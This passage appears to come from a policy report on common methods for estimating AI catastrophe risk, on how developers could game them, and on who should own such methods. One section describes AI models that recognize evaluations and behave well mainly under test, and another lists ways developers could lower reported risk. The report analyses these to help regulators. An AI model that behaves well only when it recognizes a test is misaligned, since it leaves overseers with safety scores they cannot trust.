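| 0 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 2.8 |
| 0.5 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 6 |
| 0.9 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 9.1 |

A common method needs to be only slightly better than the separate methods to beat them all if they already share most of their errors, but far better if they are independent. Such a large improvement seems unlikely for catastrophes that nobody has observed.

The table also overstates the benefit of separate methods, because it assumes that someone applies all five to the same system and averages the results. If each developer applies only its own method to its own system, each estimate is still typically wrong by a factor of ten. Letting developers choose their own methods reduces the chance that all the methods fail together, but it doesn't make any single estimate more accurate.

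### What the remedies would cost and achieve

Developers can share a method and still keep some independence. The table compares four ways of doing this, with rough judgments of cost.

| Remedy | Cost | Errors it could expose | Errors it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alternative risk model with a different structure | High | Wrong assumptions about how steps connect | Errors in data that both risk models use |
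| A second, independent team using the same method | Moderate to high | Mistakes and one team's unusual judgments | Faults in the method |
| A share of scenarios that each developer chooses freely | Moderate | Pathways missing from the common list | Pathways nobody thinks of |
| Reporting of structural disagreement | Low | Assumptions that some analysts dispute | Assumptions everyone accepts |

An alternative risk model is most useful when its errors are only weakly correlated with those of the first. Suppose one estimate has variance σ². A second team using the same method might produce an equally accurate estimate whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 with those of the first. Averaging the two would reduce the variance only to 0.95σ². With a correlation of 0.5, the variance would fall to 0.75σ². It would also fall to about 0.75σ² if the second estimate had 50 percent more variance than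 the first but a correlation of only 0.2. A regulator should therefore not reject an alternative merely because it is somewhat less accurate.

Using different models does not always require a loss of accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that many prediction tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. AI risk analysts have no record of how accurate their models are, so they would have to judge an alternative by its reasoning and by how few sources it shares with the first risk model.

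Free scenarios are the most direct protection against a pathway that everyone has missed. Suppose five developers each make a fifth of their scenarios free and, searching independently, each have a 10 percent chance of finding a particular missing pathway. The chance that at least one finds it is then 41 percent. The others benefit only if that developer tells them about the pathway, which can then be added to the common list. Each developer should report its free scenarios separately, because totals that included them would not be comparable across developers.

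Reporting disagreement is the remedy that takes the least work, because the analysts have usually debated the assumptions already. In the water example, expected harm was $30 million a year if the software and the staff looked for intruders independently, and $45 million if the staff looked only after an alarm. A developer that used the first assumption could report both totals and say that two of its five analysts preferred the second. If each developer did this, a regulator could see which assumptions analysts at several companies doubted, and spend the money for an alternative risk model on those assumptions.

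## Gaming a known methodology

Shared errors are usually accidental, but a developer may also want its estimate to be too low, because a high one can delay a release or force the company to add expensive safeguards. A developer that knows exactly how a regulator will calculate its risk can look for changes that lower the estimate without making anyone safer.

### What counts as gaming

Gaming means lowering the estimate without lowering the risk. It differs from honest optimization, in which a developer lowers the estimate by making its system safer, and from misreporting, in which a developer submits false data. Suppose the common method for estimating the risk of attacks on water utilities includes a published list of requests for phishing messages that an AI model should refuse. A developer that makes its model refuse such requests however criminals phrase them has optimized honestly.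 One that trains the model to refuse only the wording on the list has gamed the test, and one that records 20 failures as 2 has misreported its results.

In real cases, training on the published wording might also make the model slightly better at refusing other wording, and the developer might sincerely expect a larger effect. Regulators can rarely prove intent, so they should ask whether the estimated risk fell more than the actual risk.

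### When gaming pays

Suppose a developer has 100 units of effort. It spends x on reducing real risk and y on reducing only the measured indicator. Both kinds of effort have diminishing returns, and a and b measure how well each works:

true reduction = a√x

reported reduction = a√x + b√y

A developer that cares only about the reported figure does best when one more unit of effort would achieve the same in either use. That happens when:

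y ÷ x = (b ÷ a)²

The table shows the results when a is 1.

| b | Effort spent on gaming | Reported reduction | True reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 50% | 14.1 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 90% | 31.6 | 3.2 |

As gaming gets easier, the reported figure improves while the true one gets worse. A fixed public indicator makes b large because the developer knows what is measured and can reuse the same tricks for every release. Good intentions help only partly. With b at 3, a developer that valued the true reduction as much as the reported one would spend 69 percent of its effort on gaming.

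### Banks that were short of capital

The best evidence of gaming comes from banks, whose estimates researchers can compare with what happened later. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied German banks after a 2007 reform let them use their own estimates of default to set their capital. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample chose to do so, but they accounted for about half of the loans. Supervisors approved their models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's default estimates determined its capital for some loans but not for others.

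Some firms borrowed from two of these banks, and both banks estimated the firm's chance of defaulting within a year. The estimate affected capital at only one of the two, and that bank's estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower than the other bank's.

The default estimates that affected capital were also too low, averaging 1.8 percent between 2008 and 2012, while 2.1 to 3.0 percent of the borrowers defaulted each year. The estimates that did not affect capital were about right or slightly too high. Banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that the banks knew the real risk.

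The errors were largest where banks gained most from them. A small cut in the estimated default rate saves the most capital on the safest loans. In the safest quarter, firms defaulted about nine times as often as the banks had estimated. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates for the same firm in the same year. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76 percent.

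Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of outright fraud. Banks did not significantly lower their risk estimates for existing borrowers when the new rules began to apply to those loans. The underestimation was worse for loans issued after the reform, perhaps because banks had less reason to record unfavorable impressions of a borrower. The models that supervisors had approved were somewhat better than the others at predicting which firms would default, even though they underestimated the level of risk. But comparisons between banks became less reliable because the size of the error depended on each bank's incentives. Banks that were short of capital looked safer than they should have relative to other banks.

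Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, found the same pattern in trading. Banks report a daily loss that they expect to exceed on only 1 trading day in 100, or 0.63 times a quarter. Across 497 quarterly observations of large banks from 2002 to 2013, they exceeded it 0.54 times a quarter on average, slightly less often than expected. But when a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it exceeded its reported figure 1.17 more times in the next quarter. Losses should exceed a sound estimate equally often regardless of the bank's equity. The effect was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most need reliable figures.

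Banks could do much of this through choices the rules allowed. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* (Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova) found that reported risk varied systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of historical data. Banks with little equity chose less conservative methods. An AI developer that badly needs a release to satisfy its investors is in a similar position.

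### Cars that recognized their test

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognized the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory readings were accurate but did not reflect emissions in normal driving. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments.

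Carmakers also gamed tests legally, for instance by choosing favorable tires and temperatures. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that in 2001 new European cars emitted about 9 percent more carbon dioxide on the road than in official tests. By 2015, the gap was about 40 percent. The official test had barely changed in that time, so manufacturers had years to learn it.

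In 2017, the European Union added a road test for new car models that was harder to game than the laboratory test but less precise. Road results vary with traffic and weather, and partly for this reason regulators at first allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides.

### AI models that recognize evaluations

An AI model may behave differently in tests even if nobody programmed it to. Since 2025, developers and outside testers have reported models writing in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. If training rewards good behavior in situations that resemble tests, a model could learn to behave well mainly in those situations. Experts at the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues listed models' awareness of being tested among their concerns about using benchmark results in risk models.

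A good result is therefore hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-6 Astra never did, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time. The post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* cites evaluation awareness as one reason to doubt the company's evidence. The score alone cannot show whether Astra is better behaved or just recognizes tests more reliably.

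Models' awareness of being tested can also distort comparisons between them. Suppose two models each break their rules in 5 percent of real tasks, and both behave perfectly whenever they recognize a test. If one recognizes 80 percent of tests and the other recognizes 20 percent, their measured rates will be 1 percent and 4 percent, so the first will look safer even though the two are equally dangerous.

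### Choices that a shared method leaves open

Developers can also change a result without any unusual behavior by the model. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The setup is the software around the model, which controls things like what the model remembers from one move to the next. With the standard setup, the model scored 70.3 percent, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

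The setup can even change the ranking. ARC Prize's *Results* puts GPT-6.2 ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, by 100 to 97.7 percent. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Fable 5.2 was ahead with the standard setup, at 79 percent.

These differences show how sensitive scores are, not that anyone acted in bad faith. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard setup discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of a long game. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old moves raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products, so it has a good argument that they better reflect real use. *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize told The Decoder its official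 scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both setups at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A developer that wanted to publicize a high score would report 99.9 percent. If the games measured a dangerous ability, the same developer would prefer to report 17.5 percent. A rule that only required developers to run the benchmark would allow either score.

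Developers have similar freedom in choosing the compute budget. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59 percent on a simulated network attack when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of leveling off. A developer that tested with a small budget would make its model look less capable than it is.

Developers can also exploit chance. A model that completes an attack in 10 percent of runs has a 35 percent chance of failing ten times in a row. A developer that ran three batches of ten and submitted the lowest result would have a 72 percent chance of reporting no completions.

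The definition of the release condition could matter more than any test. In Anterola and colleagues' estimates, the added harm is about 120 times as high for public access with safety filters as for trusted customers only. A developer that checked little more than an email address and called this "trusted access" would lower its estimate about 120-fold while barely reducing its actual risk.

Developers could also exploit how scenarios are divided. If the limit is $100 million a year per scenario, a developer whose model adds $180 million through attacks on utilities could split them into separate water and electricity scenarios of $90 million each.

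Finally, a developer could game the choice of experts. The workshop considered specialists in the threat, professional forecasters and language models simulating experts. SaferAI's simulated experts gave lower estimates of total risk than its human panel, so a developer that wanted a low figure could choose simulated experts.

Each choice might be defensible by itself. But if a developer used all six to lower its estimate by a third each time, $30 million would become $2.6 million.

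### Countermeasures and their cost to comparability

Regulators can fix the software, compute budget and reasoning effort for everyone. Anterola and colleagues would also have developers register the number of trials in advance so they can't select the best batch. Fixed settings make results easier to reproduce, but one setup can hold some models back more than others, and attackers won't limit themselves to it. Developers could therefore report one result with the fixed setup and another with the strongest setup they can find, as ARC Prize now does with its two setups. Regulators could use the fixed-setup result for routine comparisons and the higher of the two results to check limits.

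Secret test cases make gaming less rewarding. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organization reports top scores only on task sets it keeps fully or partly private. In the earlier model with b at 3, suppose the regulator draws one of ten scenarios at random. Each trick works on only one scenario, but real safety work helps with all ten. The developer would have to spread its tricks across all ten, and the share of its effort spent on gaming would fall from 90 to 47 percent.

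Changing the scenarios makes it harder to compare results over time, because one year's set may be more difficult than the next. Regulators could correct for this by testing an older reference model on both sets. If it scored 50 on the old set and 40 on the new one, another model's score of 45 on the new set would correspond to about 55 on the old. This correction is rough, because the difference in difficulty may vary between models. Secrecy also prevents outside critics from checking whether the scenarios are sensible, so regulators should publish each set after retiring it.

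Random audits can work even if most developers are never audited in a given year. Suppose auditors detect gaming with probability q, cancel the gain and impose a penalty k times as large. Gaming stops paying when:

q(1 + k) = 1

With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the penalty has to be nine times the gain. Audits leave a mixture of corrected and uncorrected estimates, which are not comparable, so regulators should publish the original figure beside each correction. Auditors also have to be willing to object. Mosk, Ongena and colleagues found in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion* that banks inflated their capital ratios after a European exercise in 2011 without becoming less risky. The extent of the inflation varied widely between countries, which suggests that some national authorities were lenient with their own banks.

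Bank regulators also penalize estimates that later losses contradict. As *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) explains, a bank has to weigh lower capital requirements now against penalties later. Under the rules Begley and colleagues describe, a bank whose trading losses exceed its reported estimate too many times in a year needs up to a third more capital for trading. The penalties did not prevent under-reporting, partly because they came late, when a struggling bank might already have recovered. Banks just over the threshold for extra scrutiny had almost five times as many excess losses in the next quarter as banks just under it, probably because further excess losses would harm them less. Penalties should therefore keep rising steadily instead of jumping at one point.

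Errors in estimates of AI catastrophe risk could take decades to show. If a developer claims a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe and the true figure is 10 percent, there is still a 35 percent chance that ten years will pass without one. Regulators would do better to penalize errors in quantities they can check sooner. If a developer claims that its safeguard fails against 0.1 percent of attacks and auditors get through 30 times in 3,000 attempts, regulators can reject the claim immediately. Penalties can also make estimates harder to compare, because cautious developers might double their best estimates to be safe while desperate ones did not, and identical systems would then appear to differ twofold.

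A floor on risk estimates, like the one in the Basel banking rules, limits how much a developer can gain by gaming the methodology. But it also hides real differences below the floor, which removes the reward for reducing risk further.

### Are free methods harder to game?

If each developer can choose its own method, it can choose one that gives a low estimate. Suppose five methods are each typically wrong by a factor of ten, with independent errors and no overall bias. A developer that tried all five and reported the lowest result would typically underestimate its risk by a factor of about 15. If the methods' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the factor would still be about 7.

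The German evidence also suggests that rules are easier to game when they give banks more discretion. Behn and colleagues found much larger distortions when banks could estimate more of the inputs themselves, and smaller ones for the few borrowers with outside credit ratings. They think simpler rules that leave less discretion could work better.

Companies can take on more risk without breaking a fixed rule. Under the first Basel accord, banks could replace safe loans with riskier, more profitable ones in the same category. Similarly, if a method used a fixed multiplier for trusted access, AI developers could gradually relax their checks on customers and still get the same multiplier. A trick that worked for one developer would work for every developer using the same method, so all their estimates could fall together.

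However, common definitions make gaming easier to detect. All the banks had to estimate the same probability, and some of the estimates had no effect on capital, so Behn and colleagues could show that banks' estimates were too low. AI regulators could make a similar comparison by asking developers and auditors to estimate the risk of the same retired model, when the estimates have no consequences. If a developer agreed with the auditors about the retired model but estimated much less risk than they did for its own new model, the regulator would have good reason to investigate.

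Letting each developer choose its own method probably makes gaming easier than requiring a common one, because a developer can pick a favorable method before anyone has studied its weaknesses. But a common method becomes easier to game the longer it stays the same. The hardest method to game would probably have fixed definitions and settings but use test cases that developers cannot predict.

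## Who should own and update a shared methodology

A fixed method gets easier to game as developers learn it, so someone has to keep revising it. Whoever revises it can raise or lower every developer's estimate at once. Developers, governments and engineering societies all have some claim to the job, but none would do every part of it well.

### Five tasks

The job consists of five tasks, which different organizations could do.

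| Task | What the owner needs most | Who would have a conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the method | Technical knowledge and a balance of interests | Developers, who benefit from lenient rules |
| Maintaining scenarios and data | Early news of incidents | Developers whose own incidents belong in the data |
| Running the estimates | Access to unreleased AI models | Developers, who want low results |
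| Reviewing the estimates | Independence from the developer | Auditors whom the developer chooses and pays |
| Enforcing the rules | Legal power | Any body funded voluntarily by the companies it would punish |

In American nuclear power, roughly speaking, engineering societies write the standard, plant owners run the estimates, outside teams review them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides what to accept.

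AI developers will probably have to run most of their own risk estimates despite the conflict of interest, because only they can test a model throughout its training. That makes it more important for someone else to write the method and choose the reviewers.

### The industry's plan for a standards authority

The Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023, already publishes advice on thresholds and testing. Its members employ many of the people who know most about frontier models. But the Forum cannot make members follow its advice.

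In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a stronger, US-led body that would vet frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, according to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American brokers. Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the money so that the body could attract the best technical staff and pay for large-scale testing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

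For a while, the federal government seemed likely to take part. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published on July 23, suggested that industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator like FINRA. White House staff drafted an executive order, but it did not win enough support within the administration. Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea.

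On September 24, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the three companies planned to launch a body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives its tentative name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

李's Chinese summary of that reporting, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives the fullest account of the plan. The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this, but some members of the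 group doubted that it had the resources to keep up.

The case for the plan is that it could start soon and would draw on people who understand the systems. 李 reports that the White House had also told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. So the realistic alternative to the plan in late 2026 may have been no common standard.

Critics object to who would be in charge. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Others worry that the authority could become a barrier to entry, particularly for developers of open models. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum instead criticized companies and policymakers for sometimes responding to public worry by creating a new organization, which may not solve the problem.

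The comparison with FINRA also leaves out much of what makes FINRA effective. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions. As reported, the Standards Authority would have no such supervisor, and nobody has said what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

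The authority's scope is also a problem for comparability. Meta and many open-source developers would probably be outside the first round of assessments, though the authority could cover them later if their models became capable enough. A method written around hosted models might omit the most dangerous pathways to harm for open ones, and the people writing it would have little reason to notice.

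### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree on a method also have to consider antitrust law, which in the United States forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually judge technical standards by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Agreeing on how to score a model's refusal is therefore unlikely to cause legal trouble, but agreeing on when to release products is much riskier.

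In the 1970s a company called Hydrolevel sold a new safety device for boilers. An executive at the dominant rival was also vice-chairman of the boiler subcommittee at the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which later wrote the first standard for nuclear risk assessment. He helped arrange an official-looking letter implying that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe, and the rival's sales staff showed it to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME liable, even though the society had gained nothing from the letter.

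A standards body for AI could face the same danger, because its experts would mostly come from a few rival companies. The body could interpret the method in a way that disadvantages one company's approach to releasing models, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the reason was technical or commercial.

A 2004 law gives standards organizations some protection in antitrust cases. Courts must weigh the benefits of an organization's work against the harms, and an organization that notifies the government of its work faces ordinary damages instead of triple damages. To qualify, it must have open procedures, a balance of interests and an appeals process. The law does not protect the companies that take part. An authority controlled by three developers might not qualify, so there are both antitrust and governance reasons to admit outsiders.

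The companies already face legal risk. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

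Guidance is probably enough for a shared method of estimating risk, as long as the companies leave out confidential results on unreleased models and the limit on how much risk is acceptable for a release. They could publish definitions, default values and test procedures for anyone to use. The confidential results should go to a third party, since they can reveal a company's release plans to its rivals, and a government should set the limit.

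The cost of estimating risk can also exclude smaller competitors. If each estimate costs $5 million in expert time and computing, that is 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a developer earning $5 billion and 10 percent for one earning $50 million. A shared panel of experts or a simpler method for models well below the frontier would reduce the burden on small developers.

### The White House Joint Commitment

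On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to review the reports. The controls should track a model's capabilities and stop it from breaking into other systems.

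The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The text does state that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. Trump also talked of a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

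The accord originally had no deadlines. The administration's AI task force, which formally adopted its charter in October according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, has since agreed some with the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
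| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation but says it leaves questions open. Rugaber and colleagues quote the computer scientist Robin Jia, who doubts that self-policing deserves so much faith. They also quote Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, who thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

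Outside auditors are an improvement for companies that did not have them. But each company will hire its own auditor and write its own minimum standards, so six auditors may check six different things. Even if each auditor reported that its client's controls work as intended, a regulator would still not know which company's model was the most dangerous. The audits also have no set deadline.

With little effort, the task force could ask every auditor the same short list of questions, such as how many test attacks were run, with what computing budget, and how many got past the safeguards. The auditors could then report comparable measurements before anyone agrees on a full risk model.

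### Government institutes and regulators

Government institutes can employ specialists without relying on developers for funding. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have both tested frontier models before and after release. AISI began a program on technical best practice in October 2026. Both institutes belong to an international network for AI measurement, which issued guidance in July 2026. This makes the network a natural place for countries to agree on test settings.

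However, neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model, and both depend on their governments' priorities. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI and gave it a stronger focus on American competitiveness. If such an institute were the sole owner of a method, the method could change after an election even if the risk had not changed.

The EU's AI Office has the legal powers that the institutes lack. It could give developers a reason to use a common method by stating that it would accept the resulting estimates. But the companies it regulates are mostly American, and a method written by the EU alone might meet political resistance in Washington. The Office could also have a conflict of interest if it both wrote and enforced the method, because after an accident it would have to decide whether the developer or its own method was at fault.

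Members of Congress have proposed a stronger American regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills that would each create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Other main feature |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet safety standards set by the government |
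| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Developers need approval before each release of an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

Results would be easier to compare if one government team tested every company's models, because it would bring the same habits to all of them. Several private organizations would need a common protocol, and developers might hire the most lenient one. But competing testers could expose one another's mistakes, while nobody would check a single government team. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed, which Hashim and colleagues consider the Act's biggest problem.

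Amodei proposed similar legislation in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company was asking for rules that would suit it.

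A legal duty alone does not make assessments comparable, and a common method would have to fit within Amodei's 60-day waiting period. An expert panel like SaferAI's can take a month for one scenario, so evaluators could not start from scratch. They would need existing scenarios and baseline figures, and would ask experts only about what the new model had changed.

### Formal standards committees

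A formal committee could write the method and leave enforcement to regulators. In the United States, the American National Standards Institute accredits organizations that write standards. For safety standards, its rules normally limit any one interest group to a third of the committee. Under that limit, developers could supply much of the knowledge without being able to outvote everyone else.

The regulator could endorse the finished document with exceptions, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. This is useful when a committee has compromised on one point. For example, if the committee required only ten runs of a test, the regulator could require fifty and accept the rest of the document.

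Limiting each interest group's votes does not guarantee balance. A committee that counted cloud providers, investors and large customers as separate groups could still give most of its seats to people who would profit from early releases. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter about corporate climate standards, addresses this weakness by asking standards bodies to define their groups precisely, publish who funds them, and keep industry from choosing the people who represent everyone else. Small nonprofits may also need funding to participate as fully as developers, which can pay employees to attend every meeting.

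Slowness is a more serious obstacle. The European Commission asked Europe's standards organizations to deliver technical standards for the AI Act by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. An AI committee that worked at the pace of the American nuclear societies would finish its method many model generations too late. It could handle definitions and review rules, which change slowly, but it should not have to vote on every new benchmark or attack figure.

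### A panel like the IPCC

If several teams build their own risk models, someone has to interpret the results together. In climate science, the IPCC does this. Volunteer scientists write its reports by assessing published research rather than running the climate models themselves. Governments approve each report's summary line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown the conclusions.

The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its first two editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. It reviews evidence on capabilities, risks and safeguards, but does not estimate the expected harm from each company's models.

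The IPCC has two weaknesses that would matter more for AI. It is slow, with eight years between its physical science reports of 2013 and 2021. It can also leave out risks when its authors cannot agree how to quantify them. The 2007 report projected a sea level rise of 18 to 59 centimeters by the end of the century, but those figures excluded future rapid changes in ice sheet flow. The report disclosed this, yet many readers treated 59 centimeters as the upper limit. A panel on AI catastrophes would face many more such gaps, and should state a range for what it leaves out, even if the range is very wide and its members disagree about it.

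### Florida's hurricane commission

Florida has run a different kind of body since 1995. Hurricane Andrew had bankrupted several insurers three years earlier, and the remaining insurers began setting prices with computer models that simulate thousands of possible storms. Private companies owned these models and kept the details secret, so regulators could not check them. Homeowners suspected the models were an excuse for higher prices.

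The legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology. Its members include actuaries, a meteorologist, a statistician, a structural engineer and a representative of consumers. The commission does not build a model or require a particular one. It works in these steps:

1. It publishes standards for the weather, engineering, statistics, software and insurance calculations in a model, and revises them every two years.
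2. A modeling company applies, explains how its model meets each standard, and reports results in a common format.
3. A team of specialists visits the company and examines the model, including parts that are trade secrets.
4. The commission votes on each standard. A model has to meet all of them.
5. Insurers can then use the accepted model to justify their rates for home insurance.

The commission combines several approaches from other fields. Companies keep separate models, which protects against a single shared mistake, but they use the same historical storm records and report results for the same hypothetical houses. Outsiders can see how the accepted models differ without seeing the code.

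A dispute after the severe storms of 2004 and 2005 shows how much power such a body has. Modeling companies introduced versions that assumed more hurricanes over the next few years than the long-term average. Florida's commission allowed only versions based on the long-term record to be used in setting rates. This kept prices lower and made the models easier to compare, but if the companies' forecasts had been right, every model it allowed would have underestimated the risk.

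Accepted models can still give substantially different losses for the same house, so an insurer has a reason to choose the one that supports the price it wants. Florida partly counters this by paying universities to build a public model, which the state's insurance regulator can use to check the prices insurers request. An AI commission should go further and have every accepted risk model run on every developer's system, or at least publish the results of one public risk model beside each developer's own.

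The commission also has an easier subject than AI. Hurricanes hit Florida often enough for modelers to compare their results with insurance claims, and hurricanes do not change in response to better forecasts. An AI commission would have to judge many models of catastrophic risk by their reasoning alone. But the Florida commission's procedure does not depend on long records, because specialists can inspect a confidential risk model, question its builders and demand results in a common format even when nobody can test the final estimate.

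### Dividing the work

The table gives rough judgments of the candidates as they might operate for AI.

| Candidate | Expertise | Access to models | Independence | Speed | Public legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry authority | High | High for members | Low | High | Low |
| Government institute | Fairly high | Mostly voluntary | Fairly high, but exposed to politics | Medium | High |
| Formal standards committee | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Fairly high |
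| Panel like the IPCC | High | Low | High | Low | High |
| Commission like Florida's | Medium, with specialist staff | High if the law requires it | High | Medium | High |

A commission like Florida's seems the best owner for the written method, because it would not have to decide which risk model is right. A government institute could maintain the scenarios and data, since it can receive confidential incident reports and doesn't need a committee's vote to correct a number. Developers would run the routine estimates. The commission would assign the reviewers and pay them from a levy on all developers, so no company could dismiss a reviewer for being strict. A regulator would enforce the result.

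This arrangement needs legislation, which Congress may not pass. In the meantime, the industry's authority could voluntarily adopt parts of it by giving developers no more than a third of the votes, assigning auditors by lot, and publishing its method for companies that do not join. If it does none of these, regulators should treat its estimates as evidence from the companies, much as they already treat a developer's own tests.

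A weakness of this arrangement is that the same few hundred specialists would probably staff the commission, the institute and the reviewing teams, and many would have worked for the developers or hope to do so. Keeping the organizations separate therefore cannot guarantee independent judgment. Requiring reviewers to wait before joining a company they have reviewed would help, but it would also make reviewers harder to recruit.

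### When to revise the method

The owner can revise the method on fixed dates or in response to events. Fixed dates are predictable, and they allow revisions without anyone having to admit that the old version failed. But a figure can go out of date between revisions. If the number of attacks doubled every year, a figure that was correct at the revision would be half the true number after one year and an eighth after three. Rankings based on the outdated figure might still be correct, but comparisons with a risk limit would be unreliable.

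Events that should prompt a revision include:

- an AI model that solves nearly every task in a benchmark the method relies on;
- an incident that followed a pathway missing from the scenario list;
- data that contradict an assumption, such as the yearly number of attacks;
- a new way of releasing or using models, for which the method has no category.

The EU's Code of Practice combines event-triggered and scheduled updates for developers' own reports. Signatories must update their report on a model if something has materially undermined their reasons for accepting the model's risks, such as a serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable. They must also generally update reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The owner of a shared methodology could use the same rule.

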